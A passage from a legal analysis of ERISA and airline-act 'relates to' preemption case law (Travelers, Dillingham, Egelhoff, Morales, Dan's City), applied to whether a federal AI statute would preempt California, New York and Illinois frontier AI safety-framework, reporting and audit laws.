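Souter found that the main objective was to let employers run their plans the same way nationwide, without conflicting instructions from different states. Earlier cases had identified two kinds of state law that defeat that objective. Some dictate what benefits a plan must provide or how its managers must run it, and others give members an alternative way to enforce their rights. The New York surcharges did neither. They changed the relative prices of insurance policies, but a plan could still "shop for the best deal it can get" from any insurer and offer the same benefits in every state.

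He also noted that the insurers' theory would preempt state rules on the quality of hospital care and on hospital working conditions, since those raise costs for benefit plans too. Congress had given no sign that it wanted to cancel such rules. Even before states regulated the differences in hospital rates, commercial insurers paid between 13 and 36 percent more than other payers, depending on the region. Most tellingly, the Congress that passed ERISA passed another statute only months later that encouraged and funded state regulation of hospital rates, which would have made little sense if ERISA had just prohibited such regulation.

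In *Travelers*, the Court said that ERISA might still preempt a state law with such "acute, albeit indirect, economic effects" that it forced a plan to adopt particular coverage or restricted its choice of insurers. The Court did not say how large the effects would have to be. The insurers had not shown that surcharges of up to 24 percent forced anyone to switch to Blue Cross and Blue Shield.

### Dillingham: the reference test

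Two years later, in *California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement v. Dillingham Construction* (1997), the Court clarified the other half of Shaw's definition, "reference to". California required contractors on public projects to pay the local prevailing wage but allowed a lower wage for apprentices from a state-approved training program. An electronics subcontractor working on a county jail in Sonoma paid the lower wage to apprentices from an unapproved program. The state charged both the subcontractor and the main contractor, Dillingham, with a violation, and the county had to withhold money from Dillingham.

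The companies argued that the training program was an ERISA plan and that California's wage law related to it. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for another unanimous Court, ruled for the state.

He drew the reference test from what the Court had already struck down. A state law refers to ERISA plans if it "acts immediately and exclusively" upon them, or if their existence is "essential to the law's operation". The statute in Mackey v. Lanier (1988) met the first condition because it exempted only ERISA plans from a general debt-collection rule, and it was preempted even though the exemption favored the plans. The Ingersoll-Rand lawsuit met the second because the worker's claim depended on the existence of a benefit plan.

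California's wage law passed the test because it did not depend on the existence of ERISA plans. A training program counts as an ERISA plan only if it has a separate fund, and California would also approve apprenticeship programs that employers paid for out of their ordinary budgets.

The Court found no reference to ERISA plans even though nearly all the programs appear to have been ERISA plans. In the spring of 1994, California had 175 programs that employers and unions ran jointly, which by law needed a separate fund, and only 13 others, so at least 93 percent were ERISA plans. No party had shown that every program was one. A law can therefore pass the reference test even if it applies almost entirely to the object of the preemption clause, as long as it would actually apply to other things too.

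The wage law also passed the connection test. States had long regulated apprenticeship and public-works wages, and these subjects were "quite remote" from ERISA's concerns, such as reporting and fiduciary duty. California did not require programs to seek approval. Unapproved programs could still supply apprentices to private projects, and to public ones if the contractor paid full wages. Thomas concluded that the law "alters the incentives, but does not dictate the choices, facing ERISA plans".

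### Egelhoff: who gets the money

*Egelhoff v. Egelhoff* (2001) showed that the clause still had much of its force after two unanimous wins for the states. David Egelhoff had life insurance and a pension plan through his employer, Boeing, and had named his wife, Donna Rae, as the beneficiary of both. They divorced in April 1994. Just over two months later, he died after a car accident, without a will and without having changed the beneficiary forms, and she received the $46,000 life insurance payment.

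His children from an earlier marriage sued her, relying on a Washington statute that automatically canceled any gift to a spouse in such documents when the couple divorced. With the gift canceled, the children would inherit. The state's highest court agreed with them and held that ERISA did not preempt the statute.

The US Supreme Court reversed 7–2. Thomas again wrote the opinion, and this time he found a forbidden connection for two reasons.

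Washington's statute determined whom plan administrators had to pay. ERISA requires them to pay according to the plan's documents, so the state had interfered with one of ERISA's core concerns. In *Dillingham*, by contrast, California had regulated an area where ERISA had no rules.

The statute also made uniform national administration harder. An administrator could no longer rely on the name on the form, but had to find out whether some state's law had canceled the designation. The employer, the worker and the former spouse might each be in a different state. The statute protected administrators who paid a former spouse without knowing about the divorce, and let them hold the money until the family settled its dispute. Thomas replied that administrators would still risk lawsuits over what they had known, and that delay would hurt the beneficiaries.

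The children also argued that employers could opt out by writing a different rule into their plans. Thomas thought this was not enough, because an employer would still have to keep track of the laws of all 50 states to know what to opt out of. The children then argued that, on the Court's reasoning, ERISA would also preempt the "slayer" statutes that stop murderers from inheriting from their victims. Thomas left that question open, but he noted that nearly every state had such a statute, that they were much older than ERISA, and that they were "more or less uniform nationwide". State laws that closely resemble one another may therefore be easier to defend. This could help the frontier AI laws, although far fewer states have adopted them.

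Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, dissented because he saw no conflict between the Washington statute and the plan documents. The pension plan provided that if a beneficiary form was "invalid", the money would go to the worker's surviving spouse or, if there was none, to his children. It did not explain what made a form invalid, and state law had filled the gap. Breyer's reading of the documents is persuasive, but the majority was concerned about more than one plan. State rules that are each easy to follow can together place a heavy burden on an employer with workers in many states.

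### How to apply the two tests

Together these cases give a procedure for testing any state law. The wording of the connection test in step 3 follows the Court's later summary in Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual (2016).

1. Take one provision of the state law at a time. Because of the words "insofar as", part of a law can fall while the rest survives.
2. Apply the reference test. Does the provision act only on ERISA plans? If not, would it stop working if no ERISA plans existed? If the answer to either question is yes, it relates to them. Merely mentioning benefit plans in a longer list is probably not enough. The Washington statute did that, and the state's highest court found no forbidden reference. The US Supreme Court struck the statute down on the connection test alone.
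3. Apply the connection test. Does the provision govern a central matter of plan administration, such as which benefits the plan pays or who receives them? If not, does it interfere with running the plan in the same way nationwide? A provision that only raises a plan's costs normally passes, unless the costs are so severe that the plan has no real choice.
4. If the provision fails either test, check the exceptions. A law that regulates insurance, for example, may survive under the saving clause.

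The two tests are alternatives, so a state law has to pass both to avoid the exceptions stage.

Suppose a state wants more workers to have their hearing tested, and its lawmakers consider several drafts of a bill. The simplest would require every employee health plan governed by ERISA to cover a yearly hearing test. This draft acts only on ERISA plans, so it fails the reference test and would be preempted without further analysis.

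The lawmakers might then extend the duty to everyone who pays for health care in the state, including charities and public programs. The new version passes the reference test, because it would work even if no employer offered a health plan. But it fails the connection test, because it requires plans to provide certain benefits, as New York had done with pregnancy, and an employer with workers in many states would have to change its plan for this one.

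A state could instead put a 2 percent surcharge on all hospital bills and spend the money on free hearing tests. This law does not refer to benefit plans, and it affects them only by making hospital care slightly more expensive, so it should survive under *Travelers*. It might not survive if the surcharge were 200 percent and the state waived it for patients whose plans covered hearing tests. Few plans could afford not to cover the tests, so the surcharge would work much like a mandate.

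Finally, the state could require every health insurance policy sold there to include the test. Employers that buy insurance for their workers would have to buy this benefit too, so the law would relate to their plans. ERISA would still allow it as a law that regulates insurance, but the requirement would not apply to self-funded plans.

The same steps work for another "relates to" clause, with that clause's object in place of "ERISA plans". Step 3 is the hardest to transfer because it depends on what Congress wanted to keep uniform.

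### Scalia's alternative

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result in *Dillingham* but argued, in a concurrence joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, that the Court should stop treating "relate to" as a test. He wrote that applying the phrase as written was "a project doomed to failure" because everything is related to everything else. He wanted the Court to admit that its "first take on this statute was wrong" and that its recent decisions had in effect abandoned some of the earlier ones.

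Scalia proposed reading the clause as identifying the field of laws that regulate employee benefit plans, where ordinary field preemption would apply. Outside that field, ERISA would preempt a state law only if the two conflicted, as with any other federal statute.

This would probably not have changed the main results. New York's pregnancy rules would still have fallen within the field because they regulated benefit plans, and its hospital surcharges would have stayed outside it because they regulated hospital bills. The change would matter most for laws that mention or depend on benefit plans without regulating them. Such laws automatically fail the reference test, but under Scalia's approach a court would have to find that they regulated the plans or conflicted with ERISA before preempting them.

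Scalia's proposal is simpler than the current tests and relies on analysis that judges already know how to do. But it gives little effect to Congress's choice of "relate to" over narrower wording. It also leaves judges to decide what counts as regulating a benefit plan, which can be just as hard as applying the current tests.

*Egelhoff* illustrates the second problem. Four justices wanted to use ordinary field and conflict preemption, but they split evenly on the result. Scalia and Ginsburg joined the majority because they thought Washington's statute directly contradicted ERISA. Breyer and Stevens saw no contradiction and dissented.

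### Why the results are still hard to predict

Scalia counted 14 cases, including *Dillingham*, that the Court had taken since 1974 to settle disagreements among the appeals courts about ERISA preemption, and the Court had already agreed to hear two more that term. The broad clause had led to the litigation that Javits wanted to avoid.

Lower courts have complained too. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, wrote that the justices had been "at least mildly schizophrenic" about what "relate to" covers, since they had moved from a broad reading to a guarded one. According to a discussion of a Sixth Circuit case on the website Health Plan Law, the change did not bring clarity because judges have more discretion when they can reason from a statute's purposes as well as its text. That discretion gives states more room but makes outcomes harder to predict.

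Thomas, who wrote *Dillingham* and *Egelhoff*, has also become a critic of the Court's tests. He wrote separately in *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Assn.* (2020), which upheld an Arkansas law on drug reimbursement prices. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules that Arkansas Act 900, Affecting the Prices that PBMs...*, he repeated his view that the tests have strayed from the words of the statute. Scalia complained that the words themselves give judges nothing to apply, so the two might not have agreed on what should replace the tests.

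The uncertainty varies by type of state law. Laws that tell a plan what benefits to pay are usually preempted unless an exception applies, while laws that only affect prices usually survive. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit left in place an Arkansas rule on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for health plans, according to Law360's *ERISA Recap*. *Arkansas pharmacy rules survive a health fund's ERISA preemption bid* (Santiago, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case, which a health fund with 500,000 members lost.

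The law is much less settled on whether ERISA preempts lawsuits under general state law. Hospitals and doctors often call a patient's health plan before treatment to check what it will pay. If the plan then pays less, the provider may sue for misrepresentation, a state-law claim that can be brought against any business. But the dispute is also about how much a benefit plan should pay, which is close to the core of what ERISA regulates.

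Courts disagree about which of these facts matters more. *The ERISA Preemption Circuit Split Over Benefits Verification Calls* (Poindexter, 2026) describes a split between the Ninth and Sixth Circuits on whether ERISA preempts such claims. A provider's ability to sue over a telephone call may therefore depend on which court hears the case. *ERISA blocks providers' suit over La-Z-Boy plan reimbursement* (Santiago, 2026) describes another recent dispute, in which providers relied on a rate that they said the plan had promised by telephone. Their six-figure claim failed because of ERISA.

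## Whether a new technology statute would be read like ERISA

Courts would very probably define "relating to" in an AI statute the way they define it in ERISA, but they are less certain to limit the phrase the same way. Since *Travelers*, courts have based the limit on the statute's purpose, and an AI statute would have a different purpose from a law on pensions and benefits.

When Congress reuses a phrase that courts have already interpreted, judges usually presume that it intends the same meaning. The Supreme Court has called similar language "a strong indication" that judges should read two statutes alike. The presumption is strongest when the drafters could have known the earlier decisions, and drafters who put "relating to" in an AI bill now would have more than forty years of ERISA decisions to consult. This helps the states a little, because judges would probably apply the limits from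 *Travelers* and *Dillingham* to the new statute too.

### Morales: ERISA's definition in the airline act

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended most federal control of airline fares and routes. To stop the states from imposing similar controls of their own, Congress barred them from enforcing any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of an air carrier.

In 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General adopted guidelines on how state consumer protection laws applied to airline advertising. The guidelines required advertised fares to include all taxes and surcharges, and advertisements to show the main restrictions in a minimum type size. Airlines also had to offer enough seats at the advertised price to meet foreseeable demand, or state how many there were. In February 1988 seven states warned the airlines that leaving out surcharges was illegal. Texas later sent several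 of them formal notice that it would sue, but the airlines sued first.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the airlines 5–3 in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). Justice Scalia took the ordinary meaning of "relating to" from a law dictionary, as Blackmun had done in *Shaw*, and applied ERISA's definition to the airline act. A state law was preempted if it had a connection with, or made reference to, airline fares, routes or services.

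Texas raised several objections, and Scalia's answers to them would matter in an AI case:

- Texas argued that ERISA's wide reach came from its comprehensive federal scheme, which the airline act lacked. Scalia replied that the ERISA decisions had rested on the words "relates to".
- Texas argued that the clause covered only laws that actually set fares or routes. Scalia answered that Congress would then have written "regulate".
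- Texas argued that the clause spared general laws that did not single out airlines. Scalia thought this would create "an utterly irrational loophole", because a general law can damage the federal scheme as much as a specific one.
- Texas argued that a state law should survive if it agreed with federal law. Scalia found nothing in the clause to support that.

Scalia also explained how advertising rules affect fares. Nearly all the costs of a flight are fixed, so airlines sell as many expensive seats as they can to business travelers and fill the rest with cheap, restricted tickets. They need short advertisements to sell those tickets, and the guidelines made such advertisements impossible. Scalia accepted that some other laws would be too remote from fares to be preempted, and said the ruling would not lead the Court to preempt gambling and prostitution laws as applied to airlines.

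Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and by Justice Blackmun, who wrote *Shaw*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023), the dissenters believed Congress meant to preempt only state laws that relate "directly" to fares, routes or services.

*Morales* has a weakness as a precedent because Scalia's opinion relied on the broad early ERISA decisions, which the Court narrowed three years later. By 1997 Scalia himself was writing that the Court's "first take" on ERISA's clause had been wrong. A state could argue that *Morales* borrowed a reading that the Court has since given up.

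But the Court has kept applying the broad reading from *Morales* to airlines, most recently in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), where it unanimously rejected a passenger's claim that the airline had breached an implied duty of good faith by canceling his frequent-flyer status. The airline and ERISA cases now use the same definition of "relates to" with somewhat different limits.

The difference could decide AI cases. Suppose a state uses its general law against deceptive advertising to sue a frontier developer for exaggerating how carefully it tested a model. Under *Dillingham*, the state would have a good case against preemption. The law makes no forbidden reference to frontier developers, because it applies to every business, and it does not dictate how they manage risk. The state's case would be weaker under the airline decisions. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Court held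 that the airline act preempted customers' claims under Illinois's general consumer fraud law, because such laws let a state police the airlines' marketing. The customers' contract claims survived because they enforced only the airline's own promises.

### Nevils: the same words in a health insurance program

*Coventry Health Care of Missouri, Inc. v. Nevils* (2017) is the best evidence that the broad definition outlived *Travelers*. Jodie Nevils had health insurance from Coventry through his job with the federal government. Coventry paid his medical bills after a car accident, and when he won a settlement from the other driver, it claimed $6,592.24 of the money under its contract with the government. Nevils paid, then brought a class action because Missouri law bars health insurers from recovering money this way.

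The federal statute gives contract terms priority over state insurance law if the terms "relate to the nature, provision, or extent of coverage or benefits", including payments. Missouri's highest court considered this wording ambiguous, applied the presumption against preemption and ruled for Nevils.

The US Supreme Court reversed 8–0. Citing *Morales*, Justice Ginsburg wrote that Congress "characteristically" uses "relate to" in a preemption clause to reach anything that has a connection with, or refers to, the listed subjects. She added that the government had a strong interest in running the program uniformly. It also had a financial interest, since insurers in the program had recovered about $126 million in 2014, which lowered premiums.

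The facts differ from those of a dispute over AI regulation. The program insures the government's own employees, so the federal interest was unusually strong. Both sides also agreed that Missouri's rule related to health insurance, so the disputed phrase described the contract terms rather than the state law. Still, Ginsburg's sentence was about preemption clauses in general, and a developer would quote it prominently in its brief.

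### Dan's City: limits in the trucking statute

In 1994, two years after *Morales*, Congress copied the airline clause into a trucking statute and added the phrase "with respect to the transportation of property". The trucking clause preempts state laws related to a carrier's prices, routes or services with respect to that transportation.

In February 2007 a towing company, Dan's City, removed Robert Pelkey's car from his apartment building's parking lot after a snowstorm, at the landlord's request. Pelkey was confined to bed and did not know. He then went into the hospital for a foot amputation and had a heart attack during the procedure. The company scheduled an auction after its letter to him came back undelivered. Two days before the sale, Pelkey's lawyer told the company that Pelkey wanted to pay what he owed and collect the car. The company held the auction anyway, got no bids, and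 later traded the car away without paying him anything.

In *Dan's City Used Cars, Inc. v. Pelkey* (2013), a unanimous Court held that the trucking statute did not preempt Pelkey's claims for negligence and under New Hampshire's consumer protection law. Ginsburg, again writing for the Court, repeated the *Morales* definition but added that its breadth "does not mean the sky is the limit". She quoted the warning in *Travelers* against reading such clauses with "uncritical literalism", which extended the narrower reading of ERISA to a transport statute.

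She relied mainly on the added words. Pelkey complained about what happened to his car after the towing had ended, and selling a stored car is not the transportation of property. His claims also had little to do with Congress's concern about states replacing market competition with their own requirements for the services truckers must offer.

Dan's City also argued that the statute preempted Pelkey's claims because they were not on its list of exceptions. Ginsburg answered that a list of exceptions does not define the rule. Zoning laws, for example, were not on the list either, and nobody thought the statute preempted them. *Shaw* made a similar argument when it inferred a broad rule from ERISA's exception for criminal laws, and that argument now looks like a weaker guide to new statutes.

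Finally, no federal law covered the sale of towed cars, so a ruling for the company would have left owners with no remedy. Ginsburg would not attribute that design to "a rational Congress". People harmed by an AI system could make the same argument if a federal clause displaced state law and offered them nothing in its place. The argument would be weaker if the clause clearly covered their claims, because Ginsburg had already found that the statute's words did not cover Pelkey's case.

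*Dan's City* and *Nevils* are reasonably consistent. "Relate to" keeps its broad definition, but the other words in the clause and the statute's purpose limit its reach. The narrow test clause covers only "the management of catastrophic risk", and a court that followed *Dan's City* would treat those words as a limit. The broad test clause has no limiting words, so a judge looking for a limit would have to find it in the statute's purpose.

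### The presumption against preemption

The presumption against preemption helped the states win *Travelers*. *Federal Proscription on State Prescriptions* (2018), a law review article, quotes the Court's statement that it had "never assumed lightly that Congress has derogated state regulation". Because the presumption works as a tiebreaker, it matters most when a clause is vague, as "relates to" clauses usually are.

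In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), a bankruptcy case, the Court seemed to abandon the presumption against preemption for express preemption clauses. Three public utilities in Puerto Rico together owed more than $20 billion. Federal law did not let Puerto Rico put them into bankruptcy, so in 2014 it passed its own law to restructure their debts. Investment funds that held nearly $2 billion of one utility's bonds sued.

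The Court held 5–2 that the federal bankruptcy code preempted Puerto Rico's law. Justice Thomas wrote that where a statute contains an express preemption clause, "we do not invoke any presumption against pre-emption" but focus on the clause's wording. He cited *Gobeille*, an ERISA decision from earlier that year, but that decision was narrower. It held only that the presumption could not save a state law that entered an area fundamental to ERISA.

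Most appeals courts have taken Thomas's sentence at face value. Bexis (2023), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, counted ten federal appeals courts that had stopped using the presumption for express clauses by September 2023, seven of them in rulings that year. Only the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, still used it. In a 2018 medical device case, it reasoned that *Franklin* had not dealt with health and safety, which states have always regulated. The Sixth Circuit had not decided the question. Bexis plainly wants the presumption gone, but quotes each decision, so the count looks reliable for that date.

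The results in ERISA cases are less uniform. The Fifth Circuit rejected the presumption against preemption in *Dialysis Newco, Inc. v. Community Health Systems Group Health Plan* (2019), a dispute between a dialysis provider and a health plan. The Eighth Circuit did the same in a 2021 case about North Dakota's rules for pharmacy benefit managers, and also rejected the argument that health and safety laws deserve special treatment.

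The Ninth Circuit, however, applied the presumption when it upheld a Seattle ordinance on employers' health spending. JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Panel Finds No ERISA Preemption Of Seattle Health Care Ordinance* objected that the Supreme Court's latest ERISA decision, *Rutledge*, had not mentioned any presumption. ERIC (2022), an association of large employers that had challenged the ordinance, made the same objection when it asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Ninth Circuit judges who keep the presumption in ERISA cases can cite *Travelers*, which used it and which the Supreme Court has never overruled. But other Ninth Circuit panels have followed *Franklin* under other statutes, twice in 2023.

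The Ninth, Second and Seventh Circuits, which cover California, New York and Illinois respectively, have all followed *Franklin* outside ERISA, so the states should not count on the presumption against preemption when defending the frontier laws in federal court. Even if a judge applied it, a developer would argue that it protects only the states' traditional powers. The states would answer that protecting the public from mass casualties is a traditional power, and the developer would reply that no state regulated the training of AI models before 2025. Both descriptions are fair, and the Court has never settled how broadly to describe the state's power.

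Losing the presumption against preemption would hurt the states less than it seems. *Travelers* also narrowed ERISA's clause because "relate to" has no natural stopping point. In *Rutledge*, the Court upheld Arkansas's law using the narrowed tests without the presumption, so the tests can evidently work on their own.

### What Justice Thomas's approach would do

Thomas objected in *Rutledge* that the Court's tests had strayed from ERISA's words. As Courthouse News reports, he conceded that the Court had generally reached the results the text would support, but thought its approach offered "little guidance or predictability".

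Justice Thomas's own test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rutledge* decision starts from a different word in Section 514, which says that ERISA's provisions "shall supersede" state laws. To supersede something is to replace it, so Thomas would first ask whether any provision of ERISA governs the same matter as the state law, and only then whether the state law has a meaningful relationship to benefit plans. Arkansas's law easily survived this test because nothing in ERISA governed the same matter. No other justice joined his opinion.

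This reading protects states only when the federal statute uses a word like "supersede". Both test clauses instead say that "no state may enforce" certain laws, much as the airline act does, which can remove a state law without putting anything in its place. In *Wolens*, Thomas joined an opinion by Justice O'Connor that read the airline clause more broadly than the majority did and would have rejected the customers' contract claims as well. A textual approach could therefore favor the states under one AI bill and the developers under another, depending on the verb in the preemption clause.

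Courts' disagreements about ERISA's phrase would also carry over to a new clause that used it. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Fifth, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits agree with the Ninth, and not the Sixth, in the split over telephone calls about a patient's coverage. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit held in *McKee Foods Corp. v. BFP Inc* (2026) that ERISA preempts Tennessee's laws on pharmacy benefits, although the Supreme Court had upheld Arkansas's in *Rutledge*.

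### Two purposes for the same words

ERISA and the airline act both use "relates to" language, but Congress used it for different purposes. The rest of this comparison is an inference, because no court has yet decided which of the two statutes an AI preemption clause resembles.

Employers took on federal duties under ERISA. In exchange, they no longer had to comply with 50 sets of state laws, according to NCOIL's *ERISA Preemption* (2023), a presentation for state insurance legislators. The Congressional Research Service treats the fiduciary duties and the preemption clause as two core components of the statute.

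The airline act removed federal controls as well as state ones. It declared a policy of "maximum reliance on competitive market forces", and its preemption clause kept the states from replacing the federal controls with their own. But federal regulation of aircraft safety continued, and the Transportation Department kept its power over deceptive airline practices. The Court mentioned that power in *Morales* when it denied that its ruling let airlines lie to their customers.

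Because the two statutes have different purposes, courts test state laws differently under each. Under ERISA, a judge asks whether the state has regulated a central matter of plan administration or made it harder to run a plan uniformly. Under the airline act, the judge asks whether the state has significantly replaced market decisions about prices and services with its own commands. The airline test is harder for states to pass, because a law can fail it even when no federal rule covers the same subject.

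The contrast is imperfect because ERISA often preempts state benefit rules without replacing them with a federal mandate. But ERISA did regulate the people who ran the plans, which gave the Court a basis for evaluating state laws when it looked for a limit on ERISA preemption in *Travelers*.

#### A bare moratorium

The 2025 moratorium included no federal safety duties. According to Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), the US Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued for it on the grounds that differing state laws would stifle innovation and weaken the country against China. That purpose is close to the airline act's. A court that followed the analogy would ask whether a state law replaces a developer's own decisions with the state's. A duty to write and follow a safety framework clearly does, and so does a compulsory audit.

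The moratorium's trigger word, "regulating", supported a narrower reading than ERISA's, because *Morales* treats "regulate" as the narrower word Congress could have chosen. The broad test clause is the closest AI equivalent of the airline clause.

There is a good reason to resist the analogy to airline deregulation. Congress expected competition to lower fares, and passengers who dislike one airline's price can choose another. Competition is much less likely to protect people from catastrophic risk, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have been the developer's customers. A judge might therefore doubt that Congress meant to leave catastrophic risk to the market. But if the clause plainly covered state safety laws, the judge would probably still hold them preempted.

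A moratorium with no federal rules also has a constitutional problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, point out that the Supreme Court does not let Congress forbid states to legislate unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Rubenstein reports that legal scholars and state attorneys general thought the 2025 proposal was probably unconstitutional for this kind of reason, and that its supporters have since discussed adding a light federal framework to fix this.

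The airline act shows that the federal scheme can contain little regulation. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court described the airline clause as valid preemption because it gives airlines a federal right to do business free of most state regulation. Defenders of a bare AI moratorium would want to argue that it gives developers a similar right. If they succeeded, they would also have a strong argument for reading the moratorium as broadly as *Morales* read the airline clause.

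#### A bill with its own safety duties

The 2026 bills look more like ERISA because they would put federal duties on large developers. The duty of care in the reported Senate bill resembles the duty ERISA places on a plan's managers. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress usually preempts state law on a new technology only when it supplies a federal rule, so such a statute also fits the historical pattern better than a moratorium does.

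If such a bill used "relating to", a judge could infer from its duties what Congress regarded as central. State rules on the same matters would be the most likely to be preempted, even if they agreed with the federal rule, because ERISA's clause displaces consistent state laws too. A state law on a matter the bill left alone would be more likely to survive, as California's wage law did in *Dillingham*. Detailed federal duties would therefore make the preemption of state safety frameworks easier to predict and state laws on other subjects easier to defend.

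The narrow test clause would most likely appear in a bill of this kind, since recent proposals about catastrophic risk all include federal duties. Courts would most likely follow the ERISA cases in reading that clause, and the airline cases in reading the broad test clause if Congress enacted it alone. The hardest bill to classify would combine the broad clause with a few light disclosure duties. States would argue that those duties were the point of the statute, while developers would argue that they were a formality attached to a deregulatory law. In both *Travelers* and *Morales* the Court looked to Congress's declared purpose, so the findings and policy statements at the front of an AI bill could affect how much state law survives.

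## Safety frameworks, model testing and independent audits

State requirements for safety frameworks, reports on new models and independent audits are the ones that a "relates to" clause would most clearly preempt. These laws expressly apply to frontier developers, which is enough for preemption under both the ERISA cases and the airline cases. It is less clear whether a state could impose the same duties through a law written in general terms.

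### What the three laws require

California's main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. The most important are:

- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
- the safeguards it applies in response;
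- how it reviews those results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside experts to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

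Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

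The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies nearly all of this, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. That wording could matter because, according to Bullock, xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's regulator can also add reporting and publication requirements by rule.

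Illinois has the same framework and report duties and, starting in 2028, also requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with them. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

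According to the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the framework and publication duties, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether it is safe, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes these as safety audits of the models themselves. Bullock also worries that auditors will compete to be undemanding, because developers pay them and the act's standards for audits are vague.

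### Disclosing tests, running tests and letting outsiders check

A state can require a developer to disclose the tests it chose to run, to run tests the state prescribes, or to let an outsider check its work. A state could impose any one of these duties without the others.

All three states require disclosure, and Illinois also requires an outside check, but none of them prescribes a test. Under SB 53, the developer decides which dangers to measure, how much danger is too much, and which safeguards to apply. The state then penalizes a large developer that does not follow its own framework. SB 53 therefore requires more than disclosure, because a company must run the tests it has promised to run, though it could limit this duty by promising very little.

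New York came closer to regulating the tests themselves. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests. It also required safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill still let developers choose their tests, and the 2026 amendments removed both requirements.

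A duty to run prescribed tests is therefore hypothetical for now. An example would be a state law barring the release of any frontier model that could answer more than a fixed share of state-written questions about making pathogens.

### Mackey: the danger of singling out the object

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that named its target in *Mackey v. Lanier* (1988). A collection agency had won court judgments against 23 workers who owed money to its clients. The workers belonged to a plan that paid vacation and holiday benefits in several southeastern states. The agency asked a Georgia court to garnish those benefits, which would require the plan to pay the workers' money to their creditors.

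Georgia's general garnishment statute let creditors collect in this way and did not mention benefit plans. A separate Georgia provision protected the benefits of any plan covered by ERISA from garnishment.

Justice Byron White wrote that ERISA preempted Georgia's protective provision simply because it "solely applies to" ERISA plans. Georgia might have passed it to help carry out ERISA's purposes, but White held that a legislature's "good intentions" could not save a law within the clause's reach. A law review note, *Mackey v. Lanier Collections Agency & Serv., Inc*, reports that the justices were unanimous on this point.

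The justices upheld the general garnishment statute 5–4. The plan's trustees argued that this statute also related to their plan, because they would have to answer court papers, become parties to lawsuits and bear the costs. White replied that people can sue a benefit plan over ordinary matters such as unpaid rent, and ERISA provides no way to collect what they win, so Congress must have expected state collection procedures to apply. Congress had also barred creditors from taking pension benefits but not other benefits, and the Court took that omission as deliberate.

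The workers were worse off because ERISA preempted the law that protected their vacation money but not the law that let creditors take it.

### The reference test applied to the frontier laws

The frontier laws resemble the Georgia provision that was held preempted. The framework duty applies only to large frontier developers and would have no effect if none existed. All three statutes define the framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which is almost the same subject that the narrow test clause covers. The duty therefore fails both parts of the reference test under that clause.

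The text of SB 53 strengthens the developer's case. Its clause on local rules, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers rules on frontier developers "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk". A developer could quote this as the state's own description of what SB 53 does. Illinois's act similarly declares that regulating frontier models is an exclusive power of the state.

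The broad test clause is even easier to apply because every frontier model is an AI model. Illinois's audit duty fails the reference test under both clauses for the same reasons the framework duty does.

State laws that prescribe specific tests would also be preempted under the connection test. Deciding which dangers to test for, and which results should stop a release, is the core of managing catastrophic risk. Two states could also set different pass marks for a model that the developer releases everywhere at once. Prescribing tests is close to what New York did in *Shaw*, when it told employers which benefits their plans had to pay.

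The states could make several arguments in reply:

- **The burden is light.** SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. After *Mackey*, though, a law that acts only on the clause's object falls even if it is helpful or harmless.
- **The laws cooperate with federal rules.** Under Illinois's act, a developer can comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that the standard also requires independent audits. But ERISA's clause displaces state laws that agree with federal law, and Illinois would still treat a breach of the federal standard as a violation of its own act. The Supreme Court has rejected this kind of duplicate remedy under ERISA. In *Ingersoll-Rand* it struck down a Texas claim that covered the same wrong as ERISA but let workers win money damages that ERISA did not provide.
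- **The state only enforces the developer's own promises.** In *Wolens*, passengers' contract claims survived for roughly this reason. However, the airline in that case had chosen to make its promises, while California compels developers to write a framework and then penalizes them for departing from it.
- **Publishing information is different from managing risk.** This is the most natural argument under the narrow clause. But the guidelines in *Morales* covered what airlines told the public about fares, and the Court still found that they related to fares. SB 53 also goes beyond publication, because developers must implement the framework.

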